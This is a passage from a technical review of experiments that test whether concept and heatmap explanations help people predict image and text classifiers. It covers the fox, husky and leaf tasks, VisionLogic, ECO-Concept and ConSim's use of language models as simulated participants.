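| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.386 |

Colin and colleagues report a strong correlation between similarity and usefulness. They suggest that above a certain level of similarity, heatmaps might stop being useful no matter how faithful or simple they are.

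The paper's figures are inconsistent with a fixed threshold. The two highest similarity scores in the table are for the leaf task. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on that task, just above every fox score, yet it was one of the three methods that significantly improved people's predictions of the leaf classifier.

The correlation also rests on very little data. Calculated from the published scores, it is −0.75 across 18 points, which come from six methods in three scenarios. Much of it reflects differences between scenarios, of which there are only three. The foxes differ from the huskies and leaves in many ways besides similarity, including the network, the kind of photograph and the number of classes the network had learned. Any measure that happened to be highest for the foxes would have produced a correlation in the same direction.

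Within a single scenario, the correlation is −0.97 for the huskies, −0.62 for the leaves and −0.31 for the foxes. With six points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the .05 level, so only the husky result is significant. Even that result may reflect how well each heatmap found the background the classifier relied on, rather than how similar the classes are. The backgrounds were snow and grass, which look very different, so a heatmap that marked them would get a low similarity score. One that scattered specks over the dogs and wolves would get a higher score.

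### Was a missing "what" the problem?

Colin and colleagues' main hypothesis, based on the similarity results, was that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show "where" in an image the features a network uses are, but not "what" those features are.

Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to fill this gap, so the fox task was a natural test of the hypothesis. If people had lacked only the "what", CRAFT should have raised their accuracy above that of the heatmap groups. Instead, the CRAFT group scored 52.2%, below the baseline and slightly below the group given Grad-CAM, the worst of the heatmaps. CRAFT had worked well on the husky task, so it can help people in this kind of experiment.

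The result rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which adding recognizable image fragments to a heatmap solves the problem. A weaker version is still possible, in which participants needed to know what the network had detected but CRAFT's crops didn't show them. A row of fox ears clearly identifies the concept as ears, but it doesn't show which property of the ears led the network to predict one species over the other.

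#### Concepts that both classes share

Kit foxes and red foxes both have pointed ears, narrow muzzles and bushy tails. The ResNet50 learned to tell kit foxes from 999 other categories, and the features that distinguish a kit fox from a truck or a teapot apply almost equally to a red fox. Someone choosing between the two species needs the features that differ between them.

The formula that *VisionLogic* gives for one class's lead over another shows the difference. For the two foxes, it is

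$$M = b_{\text{kit}} - b_{\text{red}} + \sum_j \left(w_{\text{kit},j} - w_{\text{red},j}\right) z_j$$

where z_j is the strength of feature j in the image, w is the weight that each class gives the feature, and b is a constant for each class. The network prefers "kit fox" when M is positive. Suppose pointed ears add 5.0 to the kit fox score and 4.8 to the red fox score, while a sandy coat adds 1.0 to the first and takes 0.5 from the second. Ears are by far the most important concept for "kit fox", but they contribute only 0.2 to its lead. The coat contributes 1.5.

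ACE and CRAFT rank concepts for one class at a time, so they would put the ears first. A participant who saw ears at the top of both lists might correctly conclude that the network relies on ears, but this wouldn't help them predict which class it would choose. *VisionLogic* partly accounts for rival classes, because it adds features until the network's chosen class has the highest score. But it adds them in order of their contribution to that class, so it would also start with the ears. *VisionLogic* found that networks reuse features across many classes. In ConvNeXt, a different image network, one feature helped explain at least 1% of the sampled images in each of 534 classes.

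This problem was less severe for the husky classifier because snow, the most important feature for "wolf", also ruled out "husky".

#### Differences too fine to see

The network may distinguish the foxes by details that people can't make out in a crop. Kit foxes, for example, have large ears relative to their heads. CRAFT's enlarged crops can leave out the head, so a large ear and a small one could look much the same. ACE's resized segments have the same problem.

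#### Errors without a simple rule

The ResNet50 may have given the two species nearly equal scores on the foxes it misclassified, so a slight difference in lighting or pose could have changed its prediction. A complete explanation of such errors might have to list dozens of small influences, too many for a set of five or ten concepts to capture.

Some of the predictions counted as errors may have been correct. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 wildlife experts to check the 13,450 photographs of wild animals in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to test networks. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels incorrect. They rejected 46 of the 50 kit fox labels (92%), the fourth-highest rate among 269 classes. Members of the public had originally labeled the photographs, which were found through web searches. Luccioni and Rolnick did not check the training set,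 but its labels came from a similar process, so the network may have learned "kit fox" largely from pictures of other animals.

If a red fox is mislabelled "kit fox" and the network calls it a red fox, the network is right but its answer counts as an error. Such labels undermine the balancing of right and wrong answers, which should have kept knowledge of foxes from helping participants. Someone who recognized the real red foxes might have predicted the network better than chance without learning its rule. That could explain some of the baseline group's 59.9%, and explanations that made people stop relying on the whole animal could then have lowered their scores. Nobody has tested this, and it is unclear what the mislabelled kit fox pictures show because Luccioni and Rolnick identified the true species only for birds.

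#### Too little training

Fifteen examples may be too few to learn from. If they were evenly divided between the two species and between right and wrong answers, participants saw about four of each combination. The SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input groups improved by 11 and 13 points over the three sessions and finished slightly ahead of the baseline group, so they may have been starting to learn. But these are the two largest improvements among 11 groups, the test images changed between sessions, and scores fell for both of Fel and colleagues' concept methods. The *VisionLogic* rerun gave people 30 examples, and explanations still didn't help, although its easier task makes this weak evidence.

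#### Experiments that could separate the causes

These causes can occur together, and the existing results cannot tell them apart. Each one suggests a different change to the experiment.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes share the concepts | Rank concepts by their effect on the lead of one species over the other | Accuracy rises with the new ranking |
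| The differences are too fine | Ask people to sort unlabelled crops by class, then show them at a common scale with the features measured | People can't sort the crops, but the measurements help |
| The errors have no simple rule | Train a new network on the same photographs to use one known feature, such as ear length | Concepts help with the new network but not with the ResNet50 |
| The labels are wrong | Have fox experts relabel the images and balance them again | The baseline group's advantage over guessing shrinks |
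| Training is too short | Give separate groups 15, 60 and 200 examples, with and without concepts | The concept group pulls ahead as the number grows |

As an easier first check, researchers could have annotators record visible features of several hundred fox photographs, such as ear size, coat colour and background, and then fit a small decision tree to predict the ResNet50's answers from those features. If the tree did well on new photographs, participants would have missed a simple rule. If it predicted only 60% of the answers correctly, the annotated features would not contain such a rule, and displaying them better would be unlikely to help.

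### Does a more faithful explanation help people?

The benchmark compared heatmap methods that differ in sharpness, complexity and general appearance as well as faithfulness, so it can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues tested that effect directly in their experiment on sorting curves, which used time series and no concepts.

Each curve consisted of 200 points of random movement, with either a peak or a valley 30 points long added to it. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. The random movement produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell which peak or valley mattered without help. A heatmap marked the stretch that determined the class, but did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley there.

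In the fully correct condition, the heatmap was centred on the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways to reduce its overlap with that stretch. The heatmaps looked equally smooth and intense in all four conditions. Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, unlike in the fox task.

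| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). The 6.6-point drop at 85% was inconclusive because its interval ran from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points between 85% and 70% overlap (1.9 to 14.2).

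Between 70 and 55% correctness, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold below which further loss of correctness makes no difference. But guessing gives 50% on this task, and the 70% group was already at 54.4%, so accuracy may have levelled off just because it had little room left to fall.

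The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Participants' confidence fell much less. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% in the group with the least correct heatmaps.

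The experiment shows that faithfulness can affect prediction, which the benchmark's correlations could neither confirm nor rule out. It also supports part of the "where" and "what" hypothesis, because more than half the participants did not reach 80% accuracy even when the heatmap marked exactly the right place and the "what" was as simple as a peak or a valley.

The results may not carry over to photographs or to concept explanations. The AI was simulated and followed one simple rule, and its decisions were always right. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether the displaced heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. A concept explanation can also be wrong in more ways than a heatmap, since it might name a feature the network ignores or give the right features the wrong importance.

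### How faithful are concept explanations?

If CRAFT's concepts did not accurately describe the ResNet50, participants could have studied them carefully and still predicted badly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argued that researchers had overstated the faithfulness of methods that find concepts automatically.

Some earlier researchers, such as Fel and colleagues, deleted concepts and measured how far the class score fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations that no real image would. Other researchers used the concepts to rebuild the network's activations, then ran the rest of the original network on them. That can give accurate outputs, but a person looking at an explanation can't do the same calculation.

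Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), predicts the network's output using only a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

Here c is the amount of concept k in the image, α is the concept's importance for class i, and ŷ is the predicted score for that class. One of SURF's two error measures converts these scores into probabilities and compares them with the network's own probabilities. It ranges from 0 when the two sets are identical to 1 when they are completely different.

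Kumar and Ahuja first checked that the measure gives a higher error for worse explanations. Using the network's actual last layer as the explanation gave an error of 0. Randomizing the importances raised it to 0.862, and randomizing the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. An older measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them.

They then tested seven concept methods, not including ACE, on a ResNet50 that classified photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. CRAFT's error was 0.878, almost the same as the random explanation's. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195.

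With CRAFT's explanations, the weighted sum still picked the same top class as the network for 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. SURF also penalizes errors in the probabilities of all the other classes, which people doing forward simulation never have to state. And it treats CRAFT's Sobol indices as weights in a sum, although they have no sign.

The result is more relevant to a choice between two similar classes, where the second-ranked class matters as much as the first. Kumar and Ahuja ranked all the classes by CRAFT's weighted sum and by the network's scores, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.068. They suggest this kind of error arises partly because CRAFT and several other methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so those concepts describe other classes poorly. For the foxes, the explanation of "kit fox" may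 therefore poorly describe how the network scores a red fox.

Kumar and Ahuja did not test whether people predict a network better when its explanations have better SURF scores. Researchers could start by calculating SURF scores for the husky, leaf and fox classifiers and comparing them with the published Utility scores. This would need no new participants, but two concept methods and three scenarios would give only six points to compare.

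## Other human prediction studies, with explanations hidden or visible at test

Few experiments outside the original benchmark have asked people to predict a classifier's output from concept explanations. They differ most in whether participants can see the explanation while they predict. Colin and colleagues' protocol hides it, so participants have to learn a rule from earlier examples and apply it to a new input. When the explanation is visible, participants may be able to work out the answer from it without learning anything about the classifier.

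Researchers use the term "forward simulation" whether explanations are hidden or visible at test. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, participants see the explanation along with the input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which studies language models as predictors, also defines it this way. A visible explanation can reveal the answer to these models, as it can to people.

### Hidden at test: VisionLogic's concepts and rules

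*VisionLogic* introduces a method that starts at a network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For a given image, the method ranks the features by how much they add to the score of the class the network chose. It then adds each feature's contribution to every class's score in that order, stopping as soon as the chosen class is ahead. The median image needs one feature on a ResNet-50 and three on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network.

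The method then turns each selected feature into a rule that is either true or false for an image:

$$p_{c,j}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j(x) \ge T_{c,j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad T_{c,j} = \min_{x' \in I_{c,j}} z_j(x')$$

Here z_j(x) is the strength of feature j in image x, and I is the set of training images of class c for which the first step selected that feature. The threshold T is therefore the feature's lowest strength among those images. The rule is reversed for features with negative values.

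Finally, VisionLogic looks for the part of the image that makes the rule true. It draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the feature, puts boxes around the strongest areas and blurs what is inside them. If the rule becomes false, it keeps the boxes. If not, it includes weaker areas and tries again. If Grad-CAM never succeeds, it repeats the search with another heatmap method.

This check is weaker than it sounds. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, the search found boxes for 116 of 129 ResNet-50 rules, but randomly placed rectangles of about the same size worked for 105 of them. The accepted boxes covered a median of 46% of the image, and blurring that much of a photograph probably weakens many features. Some images also meet the minimum threshold only narrowly, so a small disturbance anywhere could make the rule false.

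### VisionLogic's experiment

Participants studied training photographs with these boxes drawn on them, then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs without boxes. The table gives each group's size and average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Explanation | Huskies | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 68.2% (25) | 89.0% (22) | 85.7% (35) |
| Control map | 63.0% (31) | 88.8% (22) | 79.7% (35) |
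| ACE | 68.7% (40) | 85.5% (27) | 80.0% (45) |
| CRAFT | 60.5% (35) | 89.4% (25) | 78.5% (40) |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% (30) | 98.1% (18) | 83.8% (35) |

VisionLogic's Utility scores were 1.25, 1.10 and 0.98. On the huskies, the VisionLogic group improved from 74.8% to 91.0% by the last session, while the baseline group improved from 65.7% to 70.3%.

The researchers analysed the scores with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks instead of averages. Scores differed significantly among the five groups on the huskies (p < .001) and on the otters and beavers (p = .009), but not on the foxes (p = .058). The researchers then compared pairs of groups with Dunn's test, correcting for the ten comparisons in each scenario.

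| VisionLogic compared with | Huskies | Otters and beavers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | p = .030 | p = .16 |
| Control map | p < .001 | p = .15 |
| ACE | p = .024 | p = .005 |
| CRAFT | p < .001 | p = .031 |

VisionLogic's lead over no explanation on the huskies has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 27 points, calculated from the published spread of individual scores. The evidence for that lead is moderate. Correcting for all 30 comparisons in the three scenarios would raise its p-value to .09, although VisionLogic's leads over CRAFT and the control maps would remain significant.

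The instructions may also have widened the gap by telling participants who saw no explanation image that they were in the control group and should try their best. People who know they are in a control group may put in less effort. This can't explain VisionLogic's lead over ACE and CRAFT, because those groups saw boxes too.

Most people can tell an otter from a beaver, so this is a different kind of task from the leaf task it replaced. The baseline group correctly predicted 84.4% of the outputs after five examples. Its average was 89.0%, so the Utility score could not exceed 1.12. The VisionLogic group came close to that limit, with seven wrong answers out of 378, but its lead over the baseline was not significant, probably because most of the baseline group did well too. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 17 points in the baseline group and 3 in the VisionLogic group, which suggests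 that a few people did badly without explanations. VisionLogic may have helped such people, or its group of 18 may have included none by chance.

### How much of the earlier advantage VisionLogic replicated

As in the original benchmark, a concept method gave its largest benefit on the huskies and no explanation helped on the foxes, but the method that helped was a new one. CRAFT had raised accuracy on the huskies by 33 points in Fel and colleagues' study, but in the rerun the group shown CRAFT explanations scored 8 points below the baseline. That deficit alone could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −18 to +2 points. The 41-point difference between the two studies is more than six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

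The baseline groups scored 68.2% and 61.6%, so the rerun's husky task does not seem to have been much harder or easier than the original. The display is a more likely cause, because the rerun showed every method's concepts as boxes to keep differences in presentation from affecting the results. This removed CRAFT's crops, which had helped people in the earlier study even without maps. Differences in the images or the classifier could also have contributed.

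ACE's gain over the baseline on the huskies fell from 9 points in the earlier study to half a point in the rerun. This result is less surprising because both estimates have margins of error of 8 points or more.

The rerun provides no new evidence that concepts are better than heatmaps, because its only heatmaps were the control maps and no group saw Grad-CAM or another established attribution method. VisionLogic's display was also close to a heatmap. Its boxes came from heatmaps and showed participants where to look, but there was no set of examples to show what the marked regions had in common. Participants who saw this display scored 85.3% on the huskies, similar to the 82.5% that Colin and colleagues' participants scored with ordinary Grad-CAM. A group that saw boxes around the strongest areas of an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap would show whether VisionLogic's features and rules added anything.

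### Visible at test: ECO-Concept

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers that stayed on the screen while people predicted the classifier's output. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, makes decisions using 20 concepts that it learns along with the task. During training, one language model describes each concept from examples, and another uses the description to highlight matching words in new texts. Training then adjusts the concepts so that the words the classifier selects better match the highlighted ones.

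The experiment used beer reviews, which the classifiers labelled positive or negative, and AG News, a set of news articles on business, science and technology, sports or world affairs. Sun and colleagues picked 20 texts from each dataset so that every method's classifier labelled about 80 to 90% of them correctly. The 24 participants, recruited on Prolific, first classified texts unaided, then saw one method's explanations and predicted the model's outputs. Three people answered each question.

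The study compared ECO-Concept with three other methods. Cockatiel applies non-negative matrix factorization, the technique behind CRAFT, to text. ConceptSHAP searches for a set of concepts sufficient to recover the model's predictions. ProtoTEx is a classifier that compares each text with learned prototypes.

| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | AG News: accuracy | AG News: confidence |
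|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Each accuracy with explanations is based on 60 answers, from 20 texts with three people per question. ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one correct answer on the beer reviews and two on AG News, which is no evidence of a difference. It beat ConceptSHAP by nine correct answers on the beer reviews, which is unlikely to be chance, and by five on AG News, which could easily be chance.

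#### Reading the answer from the explanation

The beer scores are too high to have come from judging the reviews alone. The classifier was wrong about two to four of the 20 reviews, so someone who labelled every review correctly would have matched its output 80 to 90% of the time. Three people judged each review, so six to twelve of the 60 answers were about the classifier's mistakes. People who saw ECO-Concept's explanations mispredicted the classifier only once in 60 answers, so they predicted nearly every mistake. They had no learning phase in which to discover when the classifier goes wrong, so they must have learned this from the explanations.

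The display made this easy. ECO-Concept's score for class ω is

$$\hat{y}_\omega = \sum_m W_{m,\omega}\, t_m,$$

where t is the strength of concept m in the text and W is the weight that the class gives it. The classifier chooses the class with the highest total. To help non-experts, Sun and colleagues showed participants a normalized version of each concept's contribution to the classes. Suppose "unpleasant taste" contributes 3 points towards "negative" and "clear colour" contributes 1 point towards "positive". A participant can answer "negative" without reading the review or knowing what either concept means.

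A control group could see the same contributions with the concepts renamed "concept 1", "concept 2" and so on. If this group predicted just as well, the high accuracy would come from the numbers and not from understanding the concepts.

#### The fixed order

The unaided round always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice and from seeing the texts a second time. Hase and Bansal's design has the same problem. Researchers could measure this effect by having a separate group answer twice without explanations.

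The question also changed between rounds, from asking for the correct class of the text to asking for the model's output. In the first round, a participant who thought a review was positive but expected the classifier to get it wrong had no reason to report that expectation. Part of the gain may therefore come from the change in the question.

Participants went through the same two rounds with each of the four methods, so practice and the new question can't explain the differences among them. The differences could still reflect how clearly each display revealed the answer. Accuracy was also a poor indicator of how people felt about the explanations. With Cockatiel, people were right about the beer reviews far more often than when unaided, but less confident on average.

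### Visible at test: calculating the output from concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* made the calculation an explicit part of the task. Participants saw a photograph of a place, such as a shop or a home, and a list of concepts. As they marked which concepts were present, the page updated the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

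Each class's explanation was a weighted list of concepts. In one example from the paper, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", while a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa 1.3. Participants only had to recognize the objects, without learning the weights or doing the arithmetic.

Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth saw ten example images for each class and no concepts. The 32-concept group had 50 people, who judged five photographs each because ten took too long. The other groups each had 25 people, who judged ten photographs each.

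| Explanation | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 23.9 | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 26.9 | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 22.2 | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | 60.0% | 30.2 | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The best group shown concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group shown example images, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so concepts could have been clearly better or somewhat worse. People also needed more time with concepts, even when there were only eight.

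The researchers calculated accuracy for the concept groups from the concepts participants marked, not the classes they chose. The class with the highest score given those concepts counted as the person's prediction. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, produced the same class as the model. Someone who marked every concept correctly would therefore score 100%, so every error in these figures is an error in recognizing concepts. People shown eight concepts found 72% of those present in a photograph, and people shown 32 found 57%.

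This makes the experiment a good test of whether people can follow a concept explanation, but a poor test of whether they understand the model. The weighted lists don't always give the model's output, and leaving out the photographs where they fail hides one reason people might mispredict the model in practice. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either concepts or example images helped.

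### Comparing hidden and visible explanations

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. *Overlooked Factors* is missing because it had no such comparison. Where explanations were hidden, the figures are for the huskies, the leaves (or otters and beavers) and the foxes, in that order. Where they were visible, the figures are for the beer reviews and AG News.

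| Method | Explanation at test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, original study | Hidden | +32.9, +10.9, −7.8 |
| ACE, original study | Hidden | +9.4, +3.4, −12.9 |
| VisionLogic | Hidden | +17.1, +9.2, −1.9 |
| CRAFT, rerun | Hidden | −7.7, +0.4, −7.3 |
| ACE, rerun | Hidden | +0.5, −3.4, −5.7 |
| ECO-Concept | Visible | +17.5, +15.9 |
| Cockatiel | Visible | +15.9, +12.5 |
| ProtoTEx | Visible | +14.2, +7.5 |
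| ConceptSHAP | Visible | +2.5, +7.5 |

All eight results with visible explanations are positive, while those with hidden explanations range from a large gain to a substantial loss. We would expect this if visible explanations reveal the answers. Even a confusing explanation can contain a hint about the output it explains, but that hint doesn't help people predict the output for a new input whose explanation is hidden.

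The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies with visible explanations also used text instead of photographs, different concept methods and a different kind of baseline. Hase and Bansal come closer to a direct comparison. They found that Prototype helped only while explanations stayed visible, but their two tests also asked different questions. A cleaner experiment would use one classifier and one concept method, and randomly assign people to see explanations while learning, while predicting, both or neither. The benefit to people who saw explanations only while learning would measure what they had learned about the classifier.

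Visible explanations don't always reveal the answer. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the heatmaps stayed on the screen, but people still had to learn whether a peak or a valley meant Class A. The risk of leakage depends on what the explanation shows. People can almost read the output from a list of contributions to each class, but not from a box around a fox's ears.

The right design also depends on how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to know where a classifier will fail before deploying it needs knowledge that carries over to new inputs, and only the design that hides explanations at test measures that. A doctor who reads an explanation beside each diagnosis will always have the explanation, but will usually have the model's output too and so doesn't need to predict it. A better test for that doctor would be whether the explanation helps them notice when the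 diagnosis is wrong.

### Recognizing a concept is a different task

Many studies of concept explanations never ask people to predict a classifier's output. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five sets of example images, each illustrating a different concept from the same class. They chose the set that matched the highlighted concept. They also said which concepts they could recognize and described each in one or two words.

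Participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, the paper's own method, 58% with ACE, and 34% with MCD, another method for finding concepts automatically. This shows that ConEx's concepts are easier to tell apart, but not that they help people predict the classifier. All five sets belong to the same class, and the classifier's output doesn't affect which one matches, so people could match a concept perfectly even if the classifier ignored it.

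The terminology can hide this difference. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues used the same matching task with 41 people in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, but called it "task prediction". Participants scored 70% with the paper's new method, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. They recognized half of MCD's concepts but often could not tell them apart.

In Sun and colleagues' study of beer reviews, people predicted the model's output better with ProtoTEx than with ConceptSHAP, although they recognized the two methods' concepts about equally well. They predicted the output correctly 95% of the time with ProtoTEx and 83% with ConceptSHAP. In a separate test of recognition, they tried to find the one highlighted text in four that belonged to a different concept, and succeeded 50% of the time with ProtoTEx and 48% with ConceptSHAP.

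Research on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts such as wing colour and then use them to predict the class, often measures something other than forward simulation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people play blackjack, with a model's suggestions to help them. They found more agreement between people and the model but no significant gain in accuracy. Participants could agree with the model just by accepting the suggestion on the screen, even if they could not have predicted it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) instead measures how often people correct a model's concepts, and reports that they did so much less often when the model had detected the concepts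 correctly.

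## Language models in place of human participants

Colin and colleagues' protocol costs only about $50 per scenario to test one new explanation method on people, but the cost adds up in a systematic comparison. A concept explanation combines an extraction method, a number of concepts, a way of describing them and a measure of their importance, and a researcher might want to test many combinations on several classifiers.

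In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced human participants with LLM simulators, which are language models used as the meta-predictor. They tested 24,560 combinations of classifier, texts, explanation and prompt for about $7 (an appendix gives the number as 23,360). At Colin and colleagues' rate of $1.40 per participant, assigning one person to each combination would have cost more than $34,000. Poché and colleagues describe simulators as an approximation that allows much larger experiments and can help justify a later study with people, not as a replacement for human studies.

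### How ConSim works

The classifiers in ConSim sort short texts. Some choose one of ten professions for the subject of a biography, and others judge whether a film review is positive or label the emotion in a tweet. The experiment follows the protocol that Colin and colleagues used with people, in three phases:

- In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and a list of the classes. It may also receive a global explanation, which lists the important concepts for each class.
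- In the learning phase, it receives 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. It may also receive local explanations, which list the concepts that contributed to each output.
- In the evaluation phase, it receives 20 new texts without outputs or explanations, and must give the classifier's output for each.

The classifier was wrong about half of the 40 texts, which Poché and colleagues divided at random between the last two phases.

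#### Turning concepts into a prompt

ConSim finds one set of concepts for all the classes, whereas CRAFT finds a separate set for each class. Poché and colleagues compared five extraction methods: non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which CRAFT also uses; sparse autoencoders; PCA; singular value decomposition (SVD), which is similar to PCA but does not centre the data first; and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. As a baseline, they treated each of the network's neurons as a concept.

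A language model can't read a direction in a network's activations, so ConSim describes each concept in words. The simpler method runs common words through the classifier and lists the five that activate the concept most. If the concept can take negative values, the prompt also lists the five words with the lowest activations. The other method has OpenAI's o1 model suggest labels with example sentences, then gives each concept the label whose sentences activate it most.

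A concept's importance in one text is the amount of the concept multiplied by the rate at which the class score changes with that amount. Its importance for a whole class is its highest importance in any text that the classifier assigned to that class. ConSim divides each importance by the sum of the absolute values of all the concepts' importances and converts the result to one of four symbols.

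| Share of total importance | Symbol in the prompt |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.3 | −− |
| −0.3 to −0.05 | − |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | + |
| 0.3 to 1 | ++ |

The prompt omits concepts with values between −0.05 and 0.05. In preliminary tests, the symbols worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". The symbols also show whether a concept counts for or against a class, which CRAFT's importance scores do not.

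Here is a short invented prompt for a classifier that sorts descriptions of books:

```
Predict the class of each sample.
The classes are: cookery, gardening.

Words most aligned with each concept:
concept_1: oven, flour, bake, butter, dough
concept_2: soil, prune, seedlings, compost, bulbs
concept_3: tomato, basil, bean, mint, squash

Important concepts for each class:
cookery: concept_1 ++
gardening: concept_2 +, concept_3 +

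Sample_0: Forty quick suppers with basil and tomatoes.
Sample_1: How to bake bread in a small kitchen.

Concept contributions:
Sample_0: concept_3 ++
Sample_1: concept_1 ++

Predictions:
Sample_0: gardening
Sample_1: cookery

Now predict:
Sample_20: Ten soups to make with squash and beans.
```

The classifier labelled a cookbook "gardening" because the description mentioned vegetables, much as the husky classifier labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". A simulator that has learned this from the prompt should answer "gardening" for the soup book, whereas one that simply classifies the book will answer "cookery", which probably won't match the classifier's label.

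#### Scoring and ranking

The score for a prompt is the share of the classifier's outputs that the simulator predicts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\{\Psi(x) = f(x)\}$$

X is the set of evaluation texts, f is the classifier and Ψ is the simulator. The expression after the summation sign is 1 if f and Ψ give the same answer and 0 otherwise. With 20 texts, each match adds five percentage points to the score.

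Accuracies on different datasets are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a vote and used Copeland's method from voting theory. They compared explanation methods in pairs. In each setting, the method with the higher accuracy gets two points, and a tie gives each method one. If NMF beat SVD in 60 of 100 settings, tied in 10 and lost in 30, it would have 130 of a possible 200 points, or 65%, and would win the pairing. The method that wins the most pairings ranks first. The ranking doesn't measure how much a method helps, because a win by one answer counts as much as a win by ten.

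### ConSim's results

The first column of numbers gives the ranking over all settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. The other columns compare three simulators on a smaller set of experiments, which use only the biographies and tweets.

| Explanation | All settings, GPT-4o-mini | Smaller set, GPT-4o-mini | Smaller set, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Smaller set, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
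| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ICA | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neurons as concepts | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The rankings were very similar across the three simulators, and NMF always came first. But NMF requires activations that are never negative, so Poché and colleagues could test it on only two of their five kinds of classifier, both modified to meet this requirement. On one of those two, the neurons ranked above NMF. The neurons also ranked above the sparse autoencoder with two of the three simulators, so extracting concepts was not clearly better than describing the network's existing neurons in words.

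PCA and SVD ranked below no explanation in the full experiment. Poché and colleagues report the same result for the smaller experiment, but their table places PCA above no explanation for all three simulators. The benefit of explanations also depended heavily on the dataset. Giving no explanation ranked last for the biographies but second for one set of film reviews, behind only NMF.

Poché and colleagues report that most differences between extraction methods were statistically significant. These tests probably overstate the certainty, because the thousands of settings reuse the same texts. Four datasets, five classifiers and seven random selections give only 140 sets of 40 texts, and the researchers used 40 of those sets to choose the number of concepts.

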